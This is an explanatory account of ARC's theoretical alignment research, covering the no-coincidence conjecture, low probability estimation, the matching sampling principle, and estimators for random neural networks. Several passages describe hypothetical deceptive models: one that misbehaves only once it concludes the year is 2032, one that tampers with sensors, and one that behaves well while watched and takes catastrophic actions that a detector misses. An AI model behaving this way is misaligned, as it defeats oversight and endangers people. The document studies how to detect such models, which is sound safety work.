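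One reader also objected to the informal principle. Some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and many simple programs seem to have no explanation shorter than running them, so the reader asked why coincidences should be different. Hilton answered by counting how many statements one could have made. Ten bits can specify about a thousand possibilities, and if each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten will be true for no reason. The principle applies only when a coincidence is far too improbable to expect by chance among that many candidates, as P is for large circuits. This accounts for most of the arbitrary facts the reader had in mind, but it is still an argument from intuition.

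There is a little experimental evidence. Neyman reported that ARC had looked at small reversible circuits with the property, and that the structure responsible was immediately obvious in each. However, structure is probably easiest to see in small circuits.

De Bona, who leans towards thinking the conjecture false, examined the figure of 99 per cent, which ARC admitted was a lazy choice. A verifier may wrongly accept up to 1 per cent of the circuits that lack P. De Bona's method translates the question of whether a circuit is one of these mistakes into a question about another circuit, and applies the verifier again. If each round catches at least a fraction δ of the remaining mistakes, the share left after m rounds is at most

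1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ

With δ = 0.1, for example, 22 rounds would bring it below 0.1 per cent. This requires the extra assumption that every round catches such a fraction, which he finds reasonable but has not proved. The running time and the length of the advice may also grow exponentially as the permitted share of mistakes shrinks, so the argument does not produce a perfect verifier, which would make NP equal coNP.

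In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) brought the question closer to AI by using a neural network with random weights as the circuit. The coincidence is that none of a large set of inputs makes all the outputs negative, which is only surprising if different inputs give nearly independent outputs. They found that in a deep and very wide network, the correlation between the signals from two different inputs fades to zero exactly when the activation function σ, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal input.

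The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has an average of about 0.40. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.5 at one layer, the next three layers raise it to 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74, and eventually the network hardly distinguishes them. Subtracting 0.40 from ReLU's output makes the correlation fall instead, to 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29. The result relies on an approximation that ignores some effects of finite width, and for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with the depth. The result establishes for which networks the question makes sense, but Dunbar and Aaronson did not answer the question, and no proof or refutation of either version appears to have come out by December 2026.

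### What would remain if it were true

The conjecture only requires that good advice exists, and cryptography suggests that finding it could be very hard. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a circuit with an obvious structure in this way, the original circuit and a record of the scrambling might serve as short advice, but nobody who had only the scrambled version could recover that advice in a reasonable time. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View* (2026), Mike Winer explains that ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching a network as it trains and recording each new structure as it forms.

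The advice might not be an explanation, because, as ARC acknowledged, some verifier could satisfy the conjecture with strings that do not describe a circuit's structure in any natural sense. The conjecture is also about a yes-or-no property of circuits, while ARC wants to know why a trained network has a low loss, or how often it will do something catastrophic. One reader urged ARC to prove that the conjecture implies the result it wants, and sketched a version in which the surprising property is that a language model predicts text well. ARC has not published such a proof. ARC's 2024 overview lists the no-coincidence principle as one of several subproblems. Others are how to search for explanations, how to concentrate them on dangerous behaviour, and what to do about weights that merely match some average in the data.

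ARC had already stopped working directly on the conjecture by the time it published the conjecture, and it soon shifted its main effort to competing with random sampling. The principle behind the conjecture remained part of ARC's plan, and Winer still relies on it for cases where a trained network behaves very differently from what ARC's methods predict for a random one. ARC then assumes that the difference has a structural reason, which someone could supply as advice. Winer also writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

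## Beating random sampling becomes the standard, 2024 to 2025

While ARC was still looking for a definition of an explanation, it also began working on a practical use for one, low probability estimation (LPE). This means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in random samples. In September 2024, ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* recommended the problem partly for its "relatively objective success criteria". The answer is a number with an exact mathematical definition, whereas a solution to ELK must handle informal concepts such as "diamond". In 2025, this work led ARC to a new general standard, which compares its methods with random sampling.

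### Why sampling misses rare catastrophes

Let M be a model, D a distribution of inputs, and C a catastrophe detector, a program that returns 1 if it judges the model's output catastrophic and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to estimate

P = E[C(M(x))], averaging over inputs x from D

The obvious way to estimate P is to run the model on many random inputs and count the catastrophes. If P is one in a billion, a billion runs will produce one catastrophe on average, and none 37 per cent of the time. A developer who sees none can't tell whether P is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The difference could matter later if people run the model far more often than its developers did, or look for inputs that make it misbehave.

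ARC uses a simple example to show how knowledge of a model's structure could help. Suppose the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the structure of the model and of the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent, then

P = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find such a catastrophe, but about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately.

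In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, a tester would have to write news articles from 2032 that convince the model, which may be good at spotting fakes. With a good estimator, the tester could instead fill in unknown details, such as the president's name, at random and hope that some combination would be convincing, without having to find it. The estimator might detect three neurons that each check one detail, and infer that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once.

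Developers could then use the estimate in training, with one process adjusting D to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe and another adjusting M to lower it. Ordinary adversarial training works similarly with individual inputs, but it can correct a failure only after someone finds an input that causes it.

### What the detector would have to catch

The plan also needs a catastrophe detector, for which ARC imagined using a weaker AI that people trust. The detector could spend longer on a proposed action than the model did, question the model about each part, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand. These checks would be too slow to run on every output once the model was in use, which is one reason to estimate the probability of catastrophe in advance.

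The detector would not have to be very good. In the SmartVault, an AI that tampers with the sensors might make a mistake and get caught only once in a trillion attempts. Sampling would miss this, but a good estimator might detect it, and training could then push the probability down. The estimate would not need to be very accurate either, because ARC expected a model that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe to cause one far more often than a harmless model would by accident.

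However, a clever model might know of catastrophic actions that the detector could not catch. It could take those actions and still get an estimate of zero. The detector might also raise false alarms, as image classifiers do when they misread specially altered pictures. If false alarms were more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimate would not distinguish deceptive models from harmless ones.

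ARC gave the detector low priority because it thought estimation was more likely to fail. It hoped to handle undetectable catastrophes with mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). In its 2025 version of the plan, a second program A returns 1 when an output looks harmless for an unusual reason, and training lowers the average of max{C, A} instead of C alone. Nobody has yet made MAD work, so even a perfect solution to LPE would only let developers estimate how often the detector fires, which may be less often than catastrophes happen.

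### The 2024 language-model experiments

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how likely a model is to pick one particular token (a word or part of a word) as its top choice for the next token. This event was a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, which other researchers had trained on web text and code.

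Wu and Hilton wrote eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Python code that ends in a colon, English words, Spanish words, and capital letters after the words "He screamed" or "She screamed". Each distribution draws the token at each position independently, so the English one produces strings of words, not sentences. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and tried the other four only after the methods were final. The results were similar for both groups.

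To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or fewer where there weren't enough. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for most of these tokens to come up even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the rare output more common. It then corrects for the change by counting each occurrence of the output as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is the original probability of input x. Suppose a model gives a certain output only when three particular words appear, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The output then has a probability of 10⁻⁹. If q gives each word a probability of 1/2, the output appears in one of every eight runs on average. Each occurrence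 counts as (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average over all runs is 10⁻⁹, the original probability.

The simpler version, ITGIS, treats each position in the input separately and favours tokens that tend to raise the target token's score. The other version, MHIS, changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. MHIS borrows a technique that attackers use to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

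Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) was the method closest to ARC's theory. It takes the numbers in the network's last layer, just before the network calculates a score for each token, and splits them into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled runs. One part lies along a direction chosen for its effect on the target token, and the other contains everything else. Under the presumption that the two parts are independent, QLD combines the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This makes about 4.3 billion artificial cases from 65,536 runs, and sorting avoids the need to check them one by one. The estimate is the share of cases in which the target token has the highest score.

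QLD works best when both parts matter equally to the outcome. If they did, it would need about 10,000 runs to get a positive estimate for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸. If only one part mattered, it would need about 100 million, no better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton also tried a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

### Importance sampling comes out ahead

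The measure of error had to treat a mistake at 10⁻⁹ as seriously as one at 10⁻⁵. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. An estimate of 0 has an infinite loss. Several methods often gave 0, so the researchers first adjusted every estimate q to aqᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss on tokens whose true probabilities they knew. These are the average losses. The best constant guess represents ordinary sampling.

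| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling (ITGIS) | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling (MHIS) | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling on all three models. Of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution, it beat both importance-sampling methods in only one, Spanish words on the one-layer model. Its advantage over the constant guess shrank from 32 per cent on the one-layer model to 18 per cent on the four-layer model, while MHIS's grew from 38 to 44 per cent.

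When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved but then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They concluded that QLD's assumption of independence between its two parts was poor. The parts were uncorrelated by construction, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

ARC acknowledged in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary of the experiments, that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the two it tried. It had not implemented them because it was more interested in methods like QLD. ARC reported the ranking openly in the paper's abstract, and had already written in its September post on tail risk that its approach had not surpassed importance sampling.

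ARC still preferred methods like QLD, for theoretical reasons. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given string, so importance sampling would estimate that string's probability as 0. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶. This is a good argument that searching for inputs can't always work, but it gives little reason to expect QLD, or something like it, to do better on the rare behaviours of real language models, and the experiments had given some reason to doubt that it would.

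Parulekar and Liu (2026) later studied the same models and distributions in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They object to the formula aqᶜ + b because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. The formula also helps importance sampling when that method fails completely, by turning an estimate of 0 into a reasonable one. They found that without the formula, importance sampling often gave 0 for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate.

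Their own method also works with the network's last layer. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, each bringing the target token's score closer to the highest score, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. With roughly equal penalties for guessing too high and too low, it beat all the 2024 methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when the penalties for guessing too low were much heavier, so the original ranking depended partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are also uncertain, since a token with probability 10⁻⁹ would come up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

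Importance sampling has improved too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed question. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, then correct for the change. A harmful reply is closer to the events that worry people than a single unusual token is.

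### Problems with going layer by layer

QLD analyzes only the last layer. ARC had also proposed tracking a whole distribution through the network by fitting a simple description, such as a multivariate normal distribution, to each layer in turn. Covariance propagation, from the 2022 paper, is one such method. But ARC considered the general approach fundamentally flawed, for two reasons.

The first problem is that an estimator that goes layer by layer doesn't keep track of how earlier layers computed their outputs. Let h be a complicated function that returns 0 or 1 about equally often. The first layer of a network computes h(x) and passes on both x and the result. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. The results always match, so the output is always 1. But the estimator has no record of how h(x) follows from x, so it treats the two results as independent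 coin tosses and estimates an average output of 0.5.

The other problem arises even if an estimator describes all the layers at once. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one of its N inputs, and nobody can feasibly tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N). But if the estimator only allows combinations of activations that some real input could produce, it has to find the input where the function is 1 before it can give any answer above 0. If it also allows impossible combinations, it may predict that a network's checks of its own consistency will sometimes fail, when they never can. ARC concluded that an estimate might have to come from summary statistics that don't belong to any actual probability distribution.

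### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC turned to simpler networks and asked more generally whether knowing a network's structure is always at least as useful as having random samples. ARC's matching sampling principle (MSP) is the claim that it is. *Competing with sampling* begins with a version of the principle that ARC then corrects.

Let M_θ be a network with weights θ that takes n random bits as input and returns a number. In the safety application, M_θ would include the catastrophe detector, and perhaps also a program that turns random bits into realistic inputs. The first version says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of |θ|, the size of the weights, such that for every ε > 0:

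1. G runs in at most a constant multiple of the time it takes to run M_θ on 1/ε² inputs.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. The average of m random outputs has an expected squared error of Var[M_θ(x)]/m, and here m is 1/ε². With ε = 0.01, G has about as much time as 10,000 runs of M_θ take. If M_θ outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4, so G must come within 0.005 of the true average.

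ARC's argument for the principle starts with a circuit whose average output is 0.49, although a simple heuristic argument puts it at 0.5. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, ARC expects it to have a structural cause that the explanation can point out. For example, two parts of the circuit might use the same input. In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), an estimator that doesn't account for the repeated x₂ gives an average of 1/16 instead of the correct 1/8.

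Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give 1 for no further reason. The explanation identifies those bits, and G checks all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it checks those and assumes that half of the others give 1. Its typical error is about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples.

Because of this second case, ARC asks only that an estimator match random sampling. When part of a network's behaviour is effectively random, even a perfect account of its structure may give only a small advantage over sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

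For rare catastrophes, the plan depends on that hope, because the error condition alone is easy to meet. If a catastrophe has a small probability P, the variance is about P, so the condition allows a squared error of ε²P. An estimator that always outputs 0 has a squared error of P², which is small enough whenever P is below about ε². With a budget of a billion runs, an estimate of 0 therefore meets the condition for any catastrophe rarer than about one in a billion, and LPE is meant for catastrophes that rare. The loss that Wu and Hilton used in 2024 was stricter in this respect, since it gave an estimate of 0 an infinite penalty.

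### An explanation that contains the answer

A more basic flaw in the first version is that the explanation could contain the value of E[M_θ(x)], and G could copy it. The error would be tiny, but nobody would have learned anything about the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to ask many questions instead of one. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and a random input x, and the estimator has to predict the average output for a context that it receives only after the explanation is fixed. The error condition becomes

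E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

where E_c averages over random contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over x. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts. An explanation about as long as the network can't list an answer for each, so it has to contain something that helps with contexts in general. ARC calls this its mainline version of the principle.

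The estimator only has to do well on average over contexts. ARC explains that it can't require accuracy in every context because the context c might be the code of a program that the network then runs on x. The explanation can't depend on c, so the estimator would have to estimate the output of any program without help specific to that program. But the average error can be small even if the errors in a few contexts are large, and a dangerous model may misbehave in only a few. ARC's training plan also includes a process that deliberately looks for the worst distribution of inputs, and the guarantee doesn't cover questions chosen to be difficult. The principle is still a worst-case claim about networks, since it covers every possible setting of the weights, but it is no longer a worst-case claim about the questions people ask of them.

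ARC gives two further forms of the principle. One removes ε by having a single run of the network process m inputs and return the average output. This makes the variance m times smaller and the running time m times longer, so setting ε to 1 for this larger network amounts to setting ε² to 1/m for the original. This is almost the mainline version, except that the same estimator would have to work for every m.

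The other form replaces the network with a universal computer that stops after a million steps, so θ can be any program. A solution for this case would solve the problem for every architecture. ARC also considers random programs with no explanation, and calls the resulting claim arguably bold. Given enough time, the estimator would have to reach the right answer for every program, so it would probably have to search for structure by itself.

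### Explaining a network while it trains

In the mainline version, a good explanation only has to exist, and a developer might not be able to find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights, θ = T(s). The seed covers the network's random starting weights and the random choice of training examples. In this version, every T has an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed and produces an explanation, π = E(s), in at most a constant multiple of the time T takes. The error condition is the same as before, except that it averages over seeds as well as contexts.

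The two algorithms run side by side, and E records structure as training adds it to the network. ARC gave its reason for optimism in 2024, when it discussed why accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general. It argued that a network's weights are not arbitrary because a training process chose them, using whatever information was needed to do so. ARC hopes that a second process of similar size can keep that information and use it to improve an estimate that starts by treating the network as random.

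If finding the explanation takes as long as training the network, the total computing time doubles. ARC describes this as an alignment tax of 100 per cent and "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". In 2021 Christiano and colleagues had wanted a method that needed only slightly more computation than ordinary training. Allowing it to double is a much weaker requirement, and the formal statement allows any constant multiple, so even a tax of 1,000 per cent would satisfy it. A developer in a close race might not agree that doubling is a small increase.

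The estimator doesn't have to check that its explanation is true, unlike the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture, which has to reject bad advice for nearly all random circuits. ARC gives the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can detect this but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to accept the explanation without proof. Requiring proof would mean giving the estimator up to |θ| times as long to run. For a network with a trillion weights, this could make it a trillion times slower, which ARC doesn't expect to be practical. Without proof, the estimator's accuracy depends on having the right explaining algorithm, which someone still has to invent for each way of training a network.

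### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling already runs in the permitted time and has the permitted error on average, so the principle would be almost trivial without its third condition, that the method be mechanistic. With that condition, the principle claims that a different kind of method can do as well, and the definition of "mechanistic" has to specify which kind.

ARC explains the word with an example. Suppose an explanation suggests that the average output of M_θ is 0 and says nothing else useful. The estimator then runs M_θ on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should return

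100/2ⁿ

With n = 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. The estimator has the outputs for 100 inputs but no structural evidence that the other outputs are similar. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator may not return 1 until it receives that explanation.

The answer is counterintuitive, since almost anyone who saw 100 ones in a row would expect another, but it reflects ARC's concern with models that behave well whenever someone is watching. Hilton said in his talk that sampling relies on the assumption that whatever made the output high on one input is also present on others, without finding out what it was. That assumption would fail for a model that waits until 2032. A mechanistic estimator has to identify what made the output high before it can generalise to other inputs.

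In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of its research, Winer extends the rule to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general. The same applies to any "ridiculously complicated object" built from the network, so people can't move the sampling somewhere harder to see.

The rule allows randomness. Winer gives the example of estimating the average of a function λ(i) over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where λ(i) is 1 for numbers with an even count of prime factors and −1 for the rest. A mechanistic estimator can presume that the two values are equally common and that the values are independent of one another. It may then check some numbers, even ones chosen at random. If it checks 1,000 and their values add up to 20, its estimate is 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002, while sampling would give 20/1,000,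 or 0.02. If both presumptions are right, the true average is typically around 0.00003 in size, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer. If they are wrong, the mechanistic estimate could be terrible, but ARC claims that someone could then supply a reason that would correct it.

QLD was not mechanistic under this rule either. It used values from inside the network, but it assumed that the last-layer values from 65,536 runs were representative of all the others. The 2024 experiments therefore compared importance sampling with a method that used ARC's presumption of independence, and did not test the kind of estimator that ARC now wants.

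### A condition that only ARC can check

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb is that a mechanistic method avoids random or pseudorandom sampling, but ARC says this is not entirely correct, as Winer's example shows. ARC also says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough for the principle to guide its research. In late 2025 Hilton said that few borderline cases remained, but that ARC could not yet define the word in a way that would let other people check whether a method qualifies.

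ARC also makes an exception to the rule and accepts sampling for facts about the outside world, since no one can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, for example. Winer's reason is that training has shaped the network to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. The exception is sensible, but someone has to decide which facts belong to the world and which to the network, and a network that has learned an empirical regularity contains some of both.

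The missing definition of "mechanistic" matters mainly for ARC's general principle. If ARC produces an algorithm that calculates an estimate from a network's weights and never runs the network, hardly anyone would dispute that it is mechanistic, and outsiders can measure its error and running time. To refute the general principle, a critic would have to show that for some architecture no mechanistic estimator can match sampling, and nobody can prove that about an undefined class of algorithms. ARC could always reply that the critic had overlooked a kind of mechanistic reasoning. An estimator that seemed to confirm the principle might also contain a disguised form of sampling, and ARC would have to judge whether it did.

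ARC had faced this difficulty twice before. The ELK report relied on human judgement about what a model "knows", and the 2022 paper needed a "deductive" estimator that ARC could not define. The MSP relies less on judgement because two of its three conditions are exact, but judgement is still needed to decide whether a method is of the right kind.

### ARC's account of its earlier work

When ARC presented the principle, it wrote that it previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". Research groups rarely say this about several years of their own work, and the statement is largely fair. The 2022 paper listed properties that an estimator should have, but ARC never said how accurate an estimator had to be. Hilton later said that it had always been confusing to work out why surprise accounting, or any similar requirement, was necessary. Under the MSP, an explanation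 is good if it allows accurate estimates, and it is clear why ARC would want those.

The statement leaves out the 2024 experiments, which scored several competing methods on a task. ARC's preferred method, QLD, came third of the five on average, behind importance sampling. A year later, ARC adopted a standard that uses ordinary random sampling as the baseline instead, which QLD had already beaten.

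Random sampling is easier to beat than the previous baseline, but the new standard also excludes methods like QLD, applies to every possible setting of a network's weights, and lets ARC prove results as well as measure them. Hilton said that the strongest forms of the conjecture would require a mechanistic estimator to outperform any sampling method, including importance sampling. The version ARC wrote down doesn't require this, so a method could meet it and still perform worse than the techniques developers would actually use.

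An audience member suggested to Hilton that the language-model results meant ARC did not yet have the right algorithm. Hilton agreed that ARC had not shown that the principle holds for realistic transformers. A trained model has a lot of structure, and a mechanistic estimator would have to find and use all of it, so ARC had gone back to networks with random weights, which have little structure.

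## Results on random and small trained networks, 2026

When ARC introduced the matching sampling principle in late 2025, it believed it already had an algorithm that met the standard for random networks, along with a proof sketch. About six months later, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gave the full proof and measured how well the algorithm works.

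### Wide networks with random weights

An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of weights W and then applies an activation function φ to each result. With L hidden layers of width n, the output is

M_θ(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ(W⁽ᴸ⁾ … φ(W⁽¹⁾x) …)

The networks are untrained, with weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and estimates its average output over all inputs. Wu and colleagues then average the squared error over many random networks.

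The algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, the 2022 method that carries means, covariances and higher cumulants from layer to layer. It tracks cumulants up to a chosen order K. Multiplying by the weights is straightforward. If a layer has covariance matrix Σ, for example, the result has covariance matrix WΣWᵀ. The activation function is harder. For two jointly normal quantities with covariance C, Wu and colleagues use the series

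Cov(φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)) = a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …

where the a's depend only on φ and on the mean and variance of Zᵢ, and the b's likewise for Zⱼ.

For two different neurons, the first term is nearly enough. In a network of width 256, their correlation is typically about 1/√256, or 1/16. If φ is ReLU and both variances are 1, the first term gives 0.0156 and the whole series 0.0159. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so C is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true value is 0.34. Widening the network does not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately, by expanding powers of φ as well as φ itself. When K is odd, they also track a sum of some of the next-order cumulants. Without these two changes, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, and the algorithm no longer performed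 as well as sampling. ARC says it found such details only because it had made beating sampling its goal.

The theorem holds for a fixed number of layers and a polynomial activation function, as the width n tends to infinity. The error tolerance ε may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some power of 1/n. Under these conditions the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes time of the same order, because it needs about 1/ε² runs of about n² steps each. A version of the algorithm that stores the cumulants in a compressed, factorised form takes time of order n/ε², provided ε² is at most of order 1/n², which makes it faster than sampling by a factor of order n. The theorem does not cover the networks in the main experiments, because they use ReLU, which is not a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof.

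The constant hides a weakness. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most about

c_K × (L/n)ᴷ

where c_K depends only on K. Doubling the depth with K = 3 would then multiply the error by eight, whereas the error of sampling does not grow with depth.

The researchers tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and from 2 to 12 hidden layers, using about 17 billion samples per network to estimate the true averages. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. The results that follow are for width 256.

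| Hidden layers | Factorised algorithms compared with random sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs out evenly instead of choosing them at random, improved on random sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10, so ARC's algorithms beat it too on the shallower networks. The algorithms did badly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, where tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse. The comparison counts operations, not running time. Wu and colleagues left out redundant operations that better code could avoid, and in practice minor steps took up most of the running time.

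The advantage grew for rare events. The researchers created these by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. They gave the third-order algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 random samples. With that many samples, sampling is less accurate than guessing a probability of 0 for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it beat every other method they tried for events as rare as about one in 57 million. These results are much better than those of ARC's preferred method on language models in 2024, but the rare event here is a single neuron of an untrained network crossing a threshold.

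### The base case of an induction

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, calls the result part of the "base case", by analogy with proof by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. A proof by induction establishes a claim for a starting case, then shows that if the claim holds at one step, it holds at the next. Here, the inductive step would be a procedure that updates the estimator's advice after each step of gradient descent so that its estimates stay accurate as the network learns. Hilton says ARC has a vision for this step but expects it to be much more difficult.

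Networks with random weights are easy to estimate because each neuron adds up many small, unrelated contributions, which makes its input nearly normal. The low-order cumulants then contain most of the information, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation to determine which quantities to track. Training can create dependence that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose A and B are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a network computes C = AB. Any two of the three are uncorrelated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances puts the average of ABC at 0, when it is actually 1.

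One training experiment already shows a small sign of this difficulty. The estimates can be differentiated, so Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the guarantees no longer applied once the weights started to change.

For trained networks, they suggest treating the weights as a structured part plus a random part. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 overview, Winer illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any human games. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. Together they give a short description of the network, but using it would mean repeating the training. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the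 last but quicker to run. He describes this part of ARC's agenda as full of "half-baked thoughts".

### Products of random functions

ARC also found estimators for several problems outside neural networks. In one, k flat boundaries pass through the centre of an n-dimensional space in random directions, and the task is to find the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of all of them. If hₜ(x) is 1 when x is on the positive side of boundary t and 0 otherwise, this probability is the average of the product

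h₁(x) × h₂(x) × … × h_k(x)

Each factor has probability 1/2 of being 1, so the presumption of independence gives an estimate of 1/2ᵏ. But the directions usually aren't quite perpendicular. If two of them are 60 degrees apart, for example, a random point is on the positive side of both boundaries with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4.

The algorithm that ARC sketched in 2025 multiplies in one factor at a time. After each multiplication, it replaces the result with the closest polynomial of degree at most d to keep the expression manageable. It then calculates the final polynomial's average exactly. In n dimensions, d is the largest degree for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², so in 100 dimensions, a budget equal to 10,000 samples allows polynomials of degree 2. The hard part was making each approximation fast enough.

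The same approach estimates the probability that a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula, since a formula made of clauses is true exactly when the product of its clauses is 1. It also estimates the permanent of a matrix with random +1 or −1 entries. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues published the methods as an interim update in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026). They point out that none of these problems has learned or worst-case parameters, so the estimator again needs no explanation. ARC had no general solution for boundaries whose directions come from an arbitrary normal distribution, or for those that a learning algorithm had chosen.

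### A trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network was on an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains the second. Ordinary cumulant propagation could fail here because the trained weights might make some high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones.

ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. It stores the coefficients in tables, one for each degree, and gives them to the estimator as advice. If the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples that sampling would use, the tables fit within the permitted length. ARC also believed that a second process could build the tables during gradient descent.

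The cumulants of the polynomial are infinite sums of products of these tables, and ARC had not found a fast enough way to approximate them in general. Brute force works only if the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input. ARC also warned that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice, because it would probably be complicated. ARC reported "substantial partial progress" in 2025, but no complete solution appears to have been published by early December 2026.

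This is the most informative of the unfinished problems because it is the only one that tests the explanation π. The successes on random networks and random products show that a mechanistic estimator can beat sampling when there is no learned structure to explain, but ARC's plan for AI safety depends on networks that have such structure.

### AlgZoo

Very small trained networks offer another way to study learned structure. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a set of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which it had trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest network ARC believed it "more-or-less fully" understood had 32 parameters. The next larger network it had worked on seriously had 432, and ARC had failed to understand it fully.

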